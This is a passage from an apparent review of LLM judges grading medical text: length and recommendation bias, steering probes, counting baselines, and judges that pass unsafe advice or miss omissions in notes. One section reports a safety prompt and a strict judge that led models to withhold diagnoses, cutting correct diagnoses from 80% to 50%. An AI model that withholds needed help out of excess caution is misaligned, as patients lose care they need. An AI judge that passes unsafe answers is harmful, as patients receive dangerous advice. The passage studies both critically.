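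Steering tests whether it does. In a simple version, the researcher averages the hidden states for long answers, does the same for short answers, and subtracts:

v = mean(h for long answers) − mean(h for short answers).

While the judge grades a new answer, the researcher replaces the judge's hidden state h with h + αv. A positive α moves the judge's internal representation towards that of a long answer and a negative α moves it away, while the text stays the same. If the scores change with α, the direction v affects them.

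Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues applied targeted steering to the judges' preference for AI-written answers and concluded that verbosity is a major cause of it. This fits their finding that neither the LLMs nor the experts could reliably tell whether a person or an AI had written an answer, since a judge that can't recognise AI text can still favour it if it tends to be longer.

Probing alone would have been much weaker evidence. *I built a public arena where people attack a pro-human* describes an informal experiment on a different trait, in which a direction in the hidden states separated the two kinds of text perfectly at every layer tested, but steering worked only in the early and middle layers.

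Steering along a direction for length could change the judge's response to advice as well as to length. The direction is computed from long and short answers, which differ in many ways, probably including the number of recommendations, so it may carry some information about advice.

Researchers have handled similar problems when studying self-preference. In *Manipulating Self-Preference in LLMs*, the judge chose between two summaries of 100 words each, so length couldn't affect its choice. *Breaking the Mirror* sorted examples of self-preference into justified and unjustified ones before building its steering directions. Researchers could adapt this to advice by computing a direction from answers of equal length, half of which contain an inappropriate recommendation. If steering against that direction lowered the scores of answers with bad advice but not those of answers with good advice,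 that would be strong evidence of a recommendation preference. But the method requires access to the model's internals, which rules out most of the OpenAI models used as judges in healthcare studies.

### A baseline that only counts findings

Length can also make a judge look better than it is in studies of agreement with experts. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?*, which tested Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. Jev compared AI-written radiology reports with physicians' reports and estimated how many errors the AI-written ones contained. A report that describes more findings has more chances to be wrong, so a judge could match the radiologists' error counts fairly well just by giving longer reports higher counts.

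Huang and colleagues therefore built a baseline that counts the findings in the two reports without checking whether they are correct. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two graders rank the reports identically and 0 when their rankings are unrelated.

| Method | RadEvalX, 100 report pairs | RadEvalExpert, 624 report pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Jev, one question per finding | 0.573 | 0.398 |
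| GREEN, a judge based on a language model | 0.448 | 0.180 |
| Counting findings | 0.288 | 0.261 |

Jev beat the counting baseline on both datasets. GREEN did worse than the baseline on the larger one, although the confidence intervals overlap. GREEN's score of 0.180 therefore doesn't show that it detected errors, because a method that detects none would have done at least as well.

How Huang and colleagues combined the judgments also affected the results. On 200 of the RadEvalExpert pairs, a longer version of Jev's questionnaire reached 0.320 when they summed the discrepancies, but only 0.111 when they used a score based on the proportion of matching findings, which removes most of the effect of report size. On RadEvalX the two figures were almost the same, 0.582 and 0.561.

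A study of recommendation preference could use a similar baseline by counting the recommendations in each answer, regardless of what they recommend, and comparing that count with the judge's scores and the clinicians' scores. If the count predicted the judge's scores well but the clinicians' scores poorly, the judge would need closer examination. The study should compare only answers to the same question, because some questions need more advice than others. Huang and colleagues did something similar by ranking several reports of the same examination, and Jev's lead over counting shrank but did not disappear (0.205 against 0.101).

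### A test with matched texts

An experiment that changes only the advice would provide much stronger evidence than counting. The researcher would start with an answer that clinicians consider sound and make three longer versions, one with an appropriate recommendation added, one with an inappropriate recommendation, and one with neutral filler of the same length as the recommendations.

For the sore-throat case, the additions could be these sentences of 14 words each:

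- Appropriate: "Take one 500 mg paracetamol tablet up to four times a day for pain."
- Inappropriate: "Take one 500 mg amoxicillin capsule three times a day for the next week."
- Filler: "You have had a sore throat, runny nose and cough for about three days."

The two prescriptions are about equally specific, so a judge that favours only doses and numbers should score them equally. The filler repeats what the patient already said and contains no advice.

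The judge scores each version in a separate prompt. Several clinicians score the same texts without seeing the judge's scores or knowing which sentence the researcher added. No clinician should see two versions of one case, because the difference would reveal the purpose of the test.

Let G now be the gain from the inappropriate recommendation over filler of the same length:

G = score(text with inappropriate advice) − score(text with filler).

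The bias is then

B = G(judge) − G(clinicians).

Using the filler version as the baseline, instead of the unedited answer, removes any points the judge gives for length alone. The made-up numbers below, which are average scores over many cases on a scale of 1 to 5, show why this matters.

| Version | Clinicians | Judge that rewards advice | Judge that rewards only length | Accurate judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
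| Unedited answer | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| With filler | 3.8 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| With appropriate advice | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| With inappropriate advice | 1.8 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| G, gain from inappropriate advice over filler | −2.0 | +0.5 | 0.0 | −1.8 |
| B, judge's gain minus clinicians' gain | | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.2 |

The judge that rewards only length raises its score from 3.6 to 4.0 when the answer includes the inappropriate recommendation. It raises the score by the same amount for filler, so the advice itself has no effect. Without the filler version, this judge would appear to prefer advice.

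That judge still has a bias of 2.0 because it doesn't deduct the two points that clinicians do. B therefore combines two faults, rewarding bad advice and failing to penalise it, so a researcher should always report G(judge) alongside B. For the judge that rewards advice, 0.5 of the 2.5 is a reward and the other 2.0 is a missing penalty. Only a positive G(judge) indicates a recommendation preference in the sense used here. A G(judge) near zero could mean that the judge failed to detect that the advice is wrong.

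The appropriate version guards against a different mistake, a repair that lowers the judge's scores for all advice. Such a repair would reduce B, but it would also lower the score for the paracetamol sentence, which clinicians scored 0.7 higher than filler.

The sore-throat case is probably too easy to use on its own, because the rule that antibiotics don't treat viruses is well known. A useful test would include harder errors, such as recommending a drug that is right for the disease but unsafe given the patient's kidney function, or a scan the patient already had last week.

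Such a test needn't be very large. Ansari and colleagues calculated that about 119 paired observations would give a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. With that as a rough guide, a test could use 120 cases in four versions each, for a total of 480 texts. Williams and colleagues paid their clinicians about $9.17 per response, and at that rate three ratings of every text would cost around $13,000. Clinicians in richer countries would charge more, but the sum is still modest given how many medical studies rely on the method being tested.

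### The same test as a regression

A regression gives the same answer and can handle texts that don't match perfectly. Let L be log₂ of the text's length, let A be 1 if the text contains appropriate advice and 0 otherwise, and let I be the same for inappropriate advice. Let J be 1 for a judge's score and 0 for a clinician's. Then

score = case + βL + γA + δI + J × (b₀ + b₁L + b₂A + b₃I) + error.

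The case term accounts for differences between patients. The coefficients β, γ and δ describe how clinicians respond to length, good advice and bad advice, respectively, and the terms in brackets describe how the judge differs from clinicians. b₁ is the judge's excess preference for length, and b₃ is the bias B defined above.

Suppose the unedited answers have 56 words, so that adding 14 makes them a quarter longer, which is log₂(1.25), or about 0.32, of a doubling. In the constructed table, filler lowers the clinicians' score by 0.2 points and raises the score from the judge that rewards advice by 0.2. Each doubling in length therefore lowers the clinicians' score by about 0.62 points and raises the judge's by about 0.62, which makes b₁ about 1.24. The other coefficients come directly from the table, with γ = 0.7, δ = −2.0, b₂ = 0 and b₃ = 2.5.

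The logarithm reflects the idea that a sentence matters more in a short text than in a long one. It would also let a researcher compare the results directly with the "per doubling" figures that Ansari and colleagues report.

In principle the regression also works on unedited answers, such as the 4,960 that the eight models wrote for Real-POCQi. Clinicians would have to find the recommendations in each answer and mark them as appropriate or not, and A and I would become counts. But length and advice rise together in ordinary answers. If nearly every long answer contains a lot of advice, the regression can't separate the two effects, and small changes in the data could shift the estimated effect from one term to the other. Matched texts avoid this problem because the filler version is longer but contains no more advice.

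### What length-corrected scores leave in place

Developers already correct some scores for length. A well-known early method is length-controlled AlpacaEval, which Dubois and colleagues published in 2024. In AlpacaEval, a judge compares a model's answers to general instructions with those of a fixed baseline model, and models could raise their win rate by writing more. As Huang and colleagues note, the length-controlled version uses a regression to reduce this advantage. The regression predicts the judge's choice from the model, the difficulty of the instruction and the difference in length between the two answers. The method then calculates what the win rate would have been if the two answers had been the same length.

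OpenAI's HealthBench had no separate correction for length when it came out. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) describes a GPT-4.1 judge that checked answers against physicians' criteria, with response length as one element of communication quality. A longer answer could meet more criteria, and only a criterion about length or clarity would count against it.

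Later HealthBench scores are adjusted for length. LLM Reference's *HealthBench*, a page that tracks published results, lists a GPT-5.6 model with a raw score of 55.6, an adjusted score of 57.0 and an average answer length of 1,764 characters. The adjustment can therefore add points for short answers as well as remove them for long ones. On HealthBench's harder subset, LLM Reference lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 31.1 before adjustment and 33.1 after, with an average answer length of 1,751 characters. The average length was almost the same, but the adjustment added 2.0 points instead of 1.4, so its size seems to depend on the set of questions.

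HealthBench Professional, a companion benchmark, deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) presents GPT-5.6 Terra as a lower-cost alternative to Sol. According to LLM Reference, Terra averaged 3,618 characters on this benchmark and had a raw score of 62.4. At that rate it would lose about 4.8 points and finish near 57.6. LLM Reference also warns that OpenAI's scores on this benchmark aren't comparable with Anthropic's published scores.

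A penalty like this discourages padding but does very little to discourage short bad advice. The amoxicillin sentence has 72 characters, so adding it to an answer already above the threshold would lower the score by about 0.2 points out of 100. If the judge gave even one point for the prescription, the net score would still rise.

The regression method has the same weakness. If it were applied to the constructed judge that rewards advice, it would remove the 0.2 points the judge gives for filler but leave the 0.5 it gives for the inappropriate prescription. The adjusted score would still not include the clinicians' two-point penalty.

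A length correction can make matters worse. If the regression has no terms for advice, it includes the judge's reward for recommendations in the effect of length and takes too much off the score of every long answer, including those that are long because they explain something useful. Prescribing amoxicillin takes 14 words, while explaining why an antibiotic won't help, what to do for the pain and when to come back takes several times as many, so the correction would take more off the better answer's score.

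## Decision support and counselling: whether judges notice inappropriate advice

A preference for recommendations is most harmful when the judge also fails to notice that a recommendation is wrong. A judge that favours advice but recognises dangerous advice would still mark down the antibiotic answer in the sore-throat case. Studies of decision support and counselling rarely measure the preference, but several measure whether judges miss bad advice. Their results vary widely, from judges that passed nearly every answer physicians called unsafe to judges that flagged many answers physicians considered safe.

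### Unsafe answers that pass

The most worrying result comes from *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Gershon and colleagues, 2026), which evaluated a paediatric decision-support system. The LLM judges agreed with physicians when they rated safety on an ordinal scale. But when the prompt asked for a pass or a fail, the judges passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe, so their sensitivity to unsafe answers was only 0% to 11%.

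A judge like this can still appear to agree with physicians. Suppose physicians call 10 of 100 answers unsafe, and the judge passes nine of those ten along with all the safe ones. The judge and the physicians would then agree on 91 of the 100 answers.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians say safe | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Physicians say unsafe | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 99 | 1 | 100 |

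The judge agrees with the physicians on 91% of answers and never marks a safe one as unsafe, but it catches only 10% of the unsafe ones (its sensitivity), and its kappa is only 0.17. If a clinic sent patients every answer the judge passed, 9 of the 99 would be unsafe. That is 9.1%, only slightly below the 10% expected without a judge.

The same number of mistakes can be tolerable or dangerous, depending on how common unsafe text is. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* describes a judge that misses five unsafe notes out of 100 and wrongly flags five safe ones. Its raw agreement is 90% whether 50 of the notes are unsafe or only five, but its sensitivity is 90% in the first case and 0% in the second.

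Rarity could explain the paediatric result, but so could a pass mark that is too low, even if the judge ranks the answers correctly. Suppose physicians score every safe answer 5 and every unsafe one 1, while the judge scores them 5 and 3. The two rankings are identical, but if the judge fails only answers it would score 1 or 2, every unsafe answer passes.

Developers should collect an ordinal score and a pass-or-fail verdict on the same answers before they decide what is wrong with a judge. If the judge passes unsafe answers but scores them lower than safe ones, its bar for passing is too low, and a developer could ask it for scores and fail everything below 4. If it scores both kinds of answer 5, it has not detected the difference, so no cut-off can separate them.

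In the paediatric evaluation, panels of different models agreed with physicians no more closely than the best single judge did. The judges agreed with one another more than with the physicians, and a majority vote can't remove an error that most of the panel makes.

A judge of conversations about cancer treatment was also too lenient, though much less so. In *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (2026), GPT-5-mini rated 61 of 88 pilot conversations "Strong", the top category. Two medically trained annotators rated the same conversations and, after resolving their disagreements, put only 42 in that category. The rubric was fairly strict as written, since a response was rated "Weak" if it enabled something dangerous, endorsed harmful content or promoted an unproven therapy, however many points it earned elsewhere.

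The paper describes this bias as conservative, because it makes the study's rates of unsafe responses more likely to be too low than too high. That's reasonable for researchers who want to show that models give unsafe answers. But the same bias is dangerous in a clinic that uses the judge to screen answers, because unsafe ones can get through to patients.

### How the question defines a fault

A judge may catch one kind of inappropriate advice and miss another. In *CounselBench*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) studied advice that only a licensed professional should give. They took 100 questions from CounselChat, a public forum where therapists answer mental health questions. Three LLMs answered each question, and the researchers added the therapist's answer with the most votes. One hundred mental health professionals then rated the answers without knowing who or what had written them, with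 five professionals rating each answer.

The professionals scored each answer on overall quality and other traits, and said whether it contained therapeutic or diagnostic guidance that should come only from a licensed professional. For that question they could choose yes, no or "I am not sure". The table leaves out the unsure ratings.

| Writer | Overall quality, out of 5 | Ratings that flagged medical advice |
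|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 4.29 | 14% |
| GPT-4 | 3.28 | 7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.26 | 8% |
| Therapists on the forum | 2.60 | 17% |

Llama 3.3 had the best overall rating by a full point, but the professionals flagged its answers about twice as often as the other two models' answers. An answer can therefore score high for overall quality and still overstep proper limits, even when experts do the scoring. The table doesn't show that the experts rewarded the advice they flagged, since the therapists' answers were flagged most often and rated lowest.

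Li and colleagues also had nine LLMs judge the same answers with the same rubric. The researchers report that these judges systematically overrated the models' answers and overlooked safety concerns the professionals had identified. Raw agreement would have hidden much of this, because a judge that never flagged medical advice would still agree with 83% to 93% of the professionals' yes-or-no verdicts, depending on who wrote the answers.

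The CounselBench flag differs from clinical appropriateness. Advice to start an antidepressant might be right for the person who asked, but still require an assessment by someone qualified to prescribe it. A judge that checked only whether the advice was medically sound would miss that requirement. *CARE-MH* (2026), a framework for evaluating mental health models, uses a flag for "inappropriate unlicensed medical or therapeutic advice", which seems to apply only when advice is both inappropriate and unlicensed. Under that wording, a judge could reasonably leave sound advice unflagged even if the CounselBench professionals would flag it.

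The choice of criterion matters in other clinical settings too. In the Rwandan study of 524 question-answer pairs by Williams and colleagues, even the best judge matched the clinicians on only four of eleven criteria. An average over all eleven could therefore hide where a judge fails.

Small changes to a judge's instructions can also greatly affect its verdicts. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* cites an audit of software that drafts visit notes, in which a new instruction raised the share of suspected errors that the judge confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

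### Two judges and one safety gain

Some judges are much stricter than physicians, including the main judge in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*. That study tested a safety prompt that told models to list the evidence they had and the evidence they lacked, then withhold a definite diagnosis or treatment if the information was insufficient. Four models each answered 300 cases with and without the prompt, giving 1,200 pairs of answers.

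The main judge, GPT-5.4-nano, rated 49.3% of the ordinary answers unsafe and 24.7% of the answers written with the safety prompt, a reduction of 24.7 points when calculated from the unrounded figures. Claude Sonnet 5, a judge from a different model family, scored the same pairs with the same rubric, and with its ratings the reduction was only 13.1 points. Of the 3,534 answers that both judges scored, GPT-5.4-nano alone rated 1,147 unsafe and Claude alone rated 15 unsafe.

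Physicians then reviewed 90 answers, chosen to include a high share of disputed ones, without seeing either judge's verdict. Two physicians agreed with Claude on all 46 disputed answers they could judge. The study excluded a third physician, who had labelled 87.8% of the 90 answers unsafe after labelling only 5.8% unsafe in another set, and who gave nearly identical reasons for 79 of the 90. The exclusion looks justified, although it removed the one reviewer who would mostly have agreed with GPT-5.4-nano.

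This is good evidence that GPT-5.4-nano was too strict, but much weaker evidence that Claude was right in general, because Claude had given the more lenient verdict on every disputed answer under review. To find out whether Claude misses unsafe answers, physicians would need to review many more answers that Claude passed, including those that both judges passed. The physicians also set aside 21 of the 90 answers as cut off or impossible to judge, and a disproportionate number of these were ones both judges had called unsafe.

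Some of the gap between the judges may come from how the paper defines the fault. Its introduction describes unsafe overconfidence as a definite answer based on insufficient information, with neither a clear statement of uncertainty nor a request for the missing information. The methods section joins those last two conditions with "or", so an answer that admits uncertainty but doesn't ask for a blood test could count as unsafe. The paper suggests that the judges may have interpreted the rubric differently or applied different thresholds.

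GPT-5.4-nano rated more answers unsafe than Claude did, by 54 percentage points for answers written by Gemini 3.5 Flash but only about 5 points for those written by Grok 4.3. The two judges could therefore give a developer choosing between Gemini and Grok very different impressions of their relative safety.

GPT-5.4-nano doesn't seem to favour recommendations when it acts as a judge. In one control test on cases with thin evidence, the models used the same headings as in the safety prompt but had to commit to a definite answer. The judge called 79.8% of these answers unsafe, compared with 22.9% of the answers written with the safety prompt for the same cases.

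However, a measure that treats withheld advice as safe can reward too much caution. On cases with enough information for a diagnosis, the safety prompt reduced the share of correct diagnoses from 80.3% to 50.3%. The share fell by 58 percentage points for Gemini 3.5 Flash but only 2 for GPT-5.5. Another LLM judge produced these figures and no physician checked them, so the exact sizes of the drops are uncertain. Even so, replacing a judge that favours advice with one that favours withholding it could leave patients who need treatment worse off.

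### What the judge can check the advice against

Judges can come close to physicians when answers are short and the prompt includes a reference answer. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) introduced MedQADE, a benchmark of 3,800 questions in the style of German medical exams, each with one gap to fill with a word or short term. Five LLMs answered every question. Physicians and nine LLM judges, all given a reference answer, then labelled each answer correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise to decide.

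On the 200 questions assigned to all ten physicians, the best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the physicians' consensus about as closely as a typical physician agreed with the other nine. The judge's kappa with the consensus was 0.694, and the average kappa between each physician and the consensus of the other nine was 0.709.

A shortage of wrong answers can't explain Gemini 3 Flash's 87.8% agreement with the physicians. Averaged over the five models, the physicians called only about 41% of the answers in the full benchmark correct. If the 200 questions were similar, a judge that passed every answer would have agreed with the physicians about 41% of the time. Even if all of Gemini 3 Flash's disagreements were wrong answers that it had passed, it would still have caught about 80% of the wrong answers, far more than the 0% to 11% in the paediatric evaluation.

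The tasks were very different, though. If the question is which organ makes insulin, a judge given "pancreas" as the reference answer can easily reject "liver". Several treatment plans may be acceptable for the same patient, and whether one is safe can depend on a detail in the patient's history. MedQADE contains no advice to patients, so it can't show whether Gemini 3 Flash would recognise an unsuitable recommendation.

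Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, the two judges that agreed most with the physicians, gave a definite verdict on all 19,000 answers. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3-4B abstained more than any other judges and agreed least with the physicians.

This is a problem for any plan to have physicians review only the cases that a judge marks as unsure, because these two judges would send them nothing. The "Unsure" option in *CARE-MH* is useful only if the judge uses it. Abstaining more often wouldn't necessarily help, because, as Philipp and colleagues point out, a judge would need to abstain on the answers it is likely to misjudge. Their study didn't establish whether any of the judges did.

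Information about the patient can matter as much as a reference answer. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) tested six open-weight judges on the work of AI agents that used electronic health records. It compared 416 agent runs containing planted errors with their correct counterparts. Judges that saw only the agent's final answer couldn't detect errors that left this answer unchanged, yet they flagged 56% of the correct runs.

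If a judge flags 56% of correct runs and 56% of faulty ones, its sensitivity is 56% even though it can't tell the two apart. Researchers therefore need to report how often a judge flags correct runs alongside its sensitivity.

When the judges had full information about each run, their score for distinguishing unsafe actions from correct ones reached 0.75. Including what the health record actually returned to the agent raised the score by 0.39. Judges are probably also worse at recognising unsafe written advice when their prompt leaves out the patient's record.

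The strongest result in a judge's favour comes from answers to patients' questions about surgery. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* compared a judge with physicians on 1,285 exchanges between 112 Mayo Clinic patients and an automated assistant. Both sorted each exchange into one of four categories, and they agreed on 93.1% of exchanges (kappa 0.852).

On the simpler question of whether a response was correct, the paper reports a sensitivity of 94.6% and a specificity of 90.2%. These figures seem to treat a correct response as the positive result, because together with the reported precision of 96.2% they imply that about 72% of the exchanges were positive. If so, the judge caught about 90% of the faulty responses to real patients' questions. That is a high rate, but it doesn't show how many of the errors involved unsuitable advice or how many of those the judge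 caught.

### Which experts set the standard

Whether a judge appears strict or lenient also depends on the clinicians it is compared with. In *An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis*, the judge, GPT-5, followed guidelines more strictly than the three rheumatologists did, but gave higher average scores than they did on every criterion across the ten cases.

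The table uses the study's scale, where 1 is unacceptable, 2 acceptable and 3 excellent. The counts in the last two columns are inferred from the published percentages.

| Criterion | Rheumatologists' mean | Judge's mean | Rheumatologists' "unacceptable" ratings | Judge's "unacceptable" ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 2.3 | 2.5 | 1 of 30 | 2 of 10 |
| Factual consistency | 1.7 | 1.8 | 12 of 30 | 2 of 10 |
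| Treatment appropriateness | 1.8 | 2.3 | 9 of 30 | 0 of 10 |
| Acknowledging the patient's preferences | 2.4 | 2.8 | 1 of 30 | 0 of 10 |

The gap was widest for treatment appropriateness, the criterion closest to whether a recommendation suits the patient. The judge accepted all ten treatment suggestions, while 30% of the rheumatologists' ratings on this criterion were "unacceptable". The judge was stricter only on safety, calling answers unsafe more often than the rheumatologists did.

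The rheumatologists gave five cases low average scores for factual consistency, treatment appropriateness or both. In three of these, the decision aid had recommended methotrexate again for children who had already taken it, but the rheumatologists wanted stronger treatment. In the other two, it had recommended stepping up treatment, but they preferred to wait and see how the current plan worked.

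These two cases are a small test of whether the judge penalises too much treatment as well as too little. It didn't rate the treatment unacceptable in either case. This is consistent with a preference for more treatment, but two cases are too few to establish one. The judge and the decision aid were also both OpenAI models, so they may have shared gaps in knowledge, or the judge may have favoured output from a related model.

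When the rheumatologists each wrote treatment recommendations for the same ten cases, no two of them agreed on more than one case. They also differed on safety. Two gave an average safety score of 2.1 and the third gave 2.8, so the judge, with an average of 2.5, was more lenient than the first two and stricter than the third.

Specialists disagree about judges' objections in other fields too. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* cites an audit of 124 urology consultations in which an AI auditor flagged possible problems. Three academic urologists applied the same guidelines to the same transcripts but reached only slight to fair agreement on which flags were meaningful. The auditor's measured accuracy therefore depended on which urologist's opinion was used as the standard.

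Some researchers handle this disagreement by counting the judge as correct if it matches any of the experts, but that makes the test much easier. In the cancer study, the two annotators agreed with each other on the accuracy of evidence in 60.2% of conversations. The judge agreed with one of them 64.8% of the time and with the other 62.5%, about as well as could be expected given how often they disagreed. It matched at least one of them 80.7% of the time, mainly because either annotator's answer counted as correct when they differed.

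## Hospital summaries and visit notes: what judges check and what they miss

A hospital summary or visit note has a source, either the patient's record or the consultation, so researchers can establish what the text should contain and what a judge missed. Studies of these texts suggest that judges are much better at checking statements than at noticing omissions. This may be one reason they favour recommendations, since they might credit advice for being there without considering whether the patient needed it.

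### Six judges at a German hospital

In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) tested six open-weight LLMs, ranging from 24 to 235 billion parameters, as judges of German documents from University Hospital Essen. A hospital can run open-weight models on its own computers, which matters in the European Union because data protection law restricts sending patient records to outside companies.

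| Texts | Format | Expert review |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of 105 radiology, pathology and surgery reports | Pointwise, 7 criteria | 3 or 4 clinicians per summary |
| 97 summaries of nursing records | Pointwise, 10 criteria | At least 4 raters per summary |
| 35 pairs of discharge summaries, one by a person and one by an LLM | Pairwise, 5 criteria | 4 clinicians |
| 710 sections of letters explaining a tumour board's findings and recommendations to patients | Pass-or-fail, for errors | 2 oncologists |

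On the report summaries, every judge's mean absolute error was significantly worse than the human threshold of 0.53 points. The judges did worst on succinctness, with errors of 1.05 to 1.40 points on a five-point scale. On the nursing summaries, their errors for succinctness were only 0.31 to 0.65, within the human threshold. A judge that assesses succinctness well in one kind of document may therefore do so poorly in another.

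An agreement coefficient can be high despite errors of this size. On the report summaries, the best judge reached a Gwet's AC2 of 0.87, conventionally labelled "almost perfect". Pakull and colleagues used quadratic weights, so on a five-point scale an error of one point counts a sixteenth as much as an error of four.

They looked more closely at the direction of the errors made by one of the better-aligned judges, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with example judgments in its prompt. It overrated the succinctness of the report summaries by 1.31 points on average, and its errors on this criterion were almost always too high. The table shows its average error on five other criteria.

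| Criterion | Report summaries | Nursing summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensible | +0.88 | +0.32 |
| Accurate | +0.66 | +0.56 |
| Useful | +0.54 | −0.21 |
| Organised | +0.29 | +0.53 |
| Thorough | −0.48 | −1.05 |

The judge gave high marks for brevity to summaries that clinicians found wordy, and low marks for thoroughness to summaries that clinicians found thorough enough. Pakull and colleagues consider this consistent with length bias. The judge was generous on most criteria, but generosity can't explain the low thoroughness marks. A developer who followed the brevity and thoroughness scores would make the summaries longer, and adding unneeded recommendations is one way to do that. However, no criterion covered recommendations, and the judge's error on "useful", perhaps the closest criterion, changed direction between the two datasets.

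Overrating accuracy is more dangerous, because a reader may act on a false statement in a summary.

### What replacing the experts would have changed

Pakull and colleagues also calculated how many decisions would have changed if one judge had replaced the experts in each format. They chose judges that agreed relatively well with the experts on these same texts, so a hospital that picked a judge without first comparing it with experts could get worse results.

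In pointwise grading, the judge's score differed from the experts' in 57.2% of cases. Many of these differences were probably small, since the average error on most criteria was below one point.

In pairwise grading, the verdict changed in 41.7% of comparisons. It changed least often (22.9%) when the question was which summary seemed human-written, and most often (54.3%) when the question was which summary had more clinical utility. The experts preferred the human-written summary in 84.6% of comparisons and the LLM's in 7.4%, and called the rest ties. The judge preferred the LLM's summary in 33.7% of comparisons and never called a tie.

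However, the judge did not always favour the LLM's text. The percentages correspond to 175 comparisons. The experts preferred the LLM's text in 13 of them, and the totals add up only if the judge reversed at least seven of those 13 decisions.

Swapping the order of the two summaries also changed 17% to 34% of verdicts, depending on the judge, and every judge switched towards the LLM's summary more often than towards the human one. Qwen3-235B, the Alibaba model that had written the LLM summaries, was also one of the judges, but other judges favoured its summaries more strongly than it did. Pakull and colleagues therefore attribute the preference mainly to stylistic features that LLM texts share.

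In pass-or-fail grading, the chosen judge, a version of Qwen3-235B that answers without a separate reasoning stage, caught 89.8% of the errors that either oncologist had called major or critical. That is far better than the paediatric judges that passed nearly every unsafe answer. But the Qwen judge also flagged many sound sections, and its agreement with the oncologists was the lowest of any judge tested (AC1 0.52). The reasoning version of the same model flagged fewer sound sections but caught only 62% of the errors with the same prompt. MedGemma 27B, a medical model from Google, caught 13%.

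In these datasets, the patient letters come closest to testing inappropriate advice, because they pass on the tumour board's recommendations. The published results don't separate wrong recommendations from other errors, so the 90% may not apply to wrong recommendations alone.

### Rules, examples and a panel of judges

Each judge first received a baseline prompt containing the rubric as the human raters had seen it. A "rule" prompt added definitions from the codebook used to train those raters, and a "demo" prompt added example judgments instead.

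| Format | Effect of rules | Effect of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, mean absolute error | Worse for every model | Better for three models, slightly worse for one |
| Pairwise, accuracy | 9.6 points better for one model, 2.9 to 7.0 points worse for three | Better for all six, by up to 14.2 points |
| Pass-or-fail, sensitivity | 7.5 to 10.2 points better for four models, 9.8 points worse for MedGemma | 16.7 points better for one model, 14.8 points worse for another |

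No prompt improved all three formats for any model. Surprisingly, rules made pointwise grading worse, even though the same definitions had helped to train people. Pakull and colleagues suggest that a written definition overrides what a model has already learned about a word like "thorough", whereas examples refine it. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

Rules seem more useful when the judge has to find errors, but part of the gain may come from the judge flagging more text of every kind. The judge with the highest sensitivity used the rule prompt and also had the lowest agreement.

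A fourth configuration was a panel of three of the models, each using the baseline prompt, that decided by majority vote. In pointwise grading, the panel's scores varied less between runs than those of the reasoning models, but more than those of two single models. In pairwise grading, the panel still favoured LLM-written summaries. Pakull and colleagues found no measurable gain, in any grading format, that would justify running three models instead of one.

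### Facts removed from visit notes

AI scribes are programs that listen to a consultation and draft the visit note. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* gives the example of a faulty note that omits the instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. A judge that passes this note has overlooked a missing recommendation that the patient needed.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether judges catch such omissions, using pairs of notes that differed by one error. They couldn't use clinicians' existing notes as the correct versions, because all 98 that they checked differed materially from the transcript. Instead, an LLM listed the facts in each transcript without seeing any note, other LLM calls checked the list, and the researchers used it to repair the clinician's note. They then made flawed copies of the repaired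 notes:

- 293 copies lacked a fact. In 150 of these no trace of it remained, in 86 a fragment survived, and in 57 the note still stated the fact somewhere else.
- 95 copies contained an added statement.
- 107 copies contained an altered statement.

Removing a fact completely was hard because notes repeat information. A panel of models accepted only 71 of 126 attempts and rejected the rest, mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally.

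The judges were eight variants of one GPT-family model, and each received the transcript and a note. Some checked only whether the transcript supported the note, while others also checked for important omissions. Each gave either a yes-or-no verdict or a score from 0 to 10, and the researchers ran each either once or eight times per note.

The main measure was paired discrimination:

D = (pairs where the flawed note scored lower + half of the ties) / all pairs.

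D is the share of pairs in which a judge scores the flawed note below the intact one, with ties counted as half, so a judge that guesses gets 0.5. The eight judge variants reached 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered statements but only 0.50 to 0.63 on missing facts. Most failures were ties. One variant that scored notes for completeness gave both notes the same score in 63% of pairs and scored the flawed one lower in 27%, so its D was about 0.585 (0.27 + 0.63/2).

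A clinic has only one version of each note, which makes missing facts harder to detect. The best yes-or-no variant flagged 42.3% of notes with a missing fact, but also 32.1% of intact ones. Adding completeness to the instructions, running the judge more often and having software rewrite the prompt mostly changed how many notes the judge flagged, and did little to help it distinguish incomplete notes from intact ones.

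Two methods worked better. In the first, one call to a model lists the facts in the transcript, a second grades their importance, and a third checks whether the note contains each fact. The system flags the note if a critical fact is missing. The second method puts the same procedure into a single prompt written by an optimisation program and lets the judge reason at greater length.

| Judge | D, missing facts | D, added or altered statements | Flawed notes flagged (missing fact) | Intact notes flagged |
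|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight variants on missing facts | 0.63 | 0.94 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Fact-by-fact checks | 0.80 | 0.66 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single prompt with reasoning | 0.67 | 0.98 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

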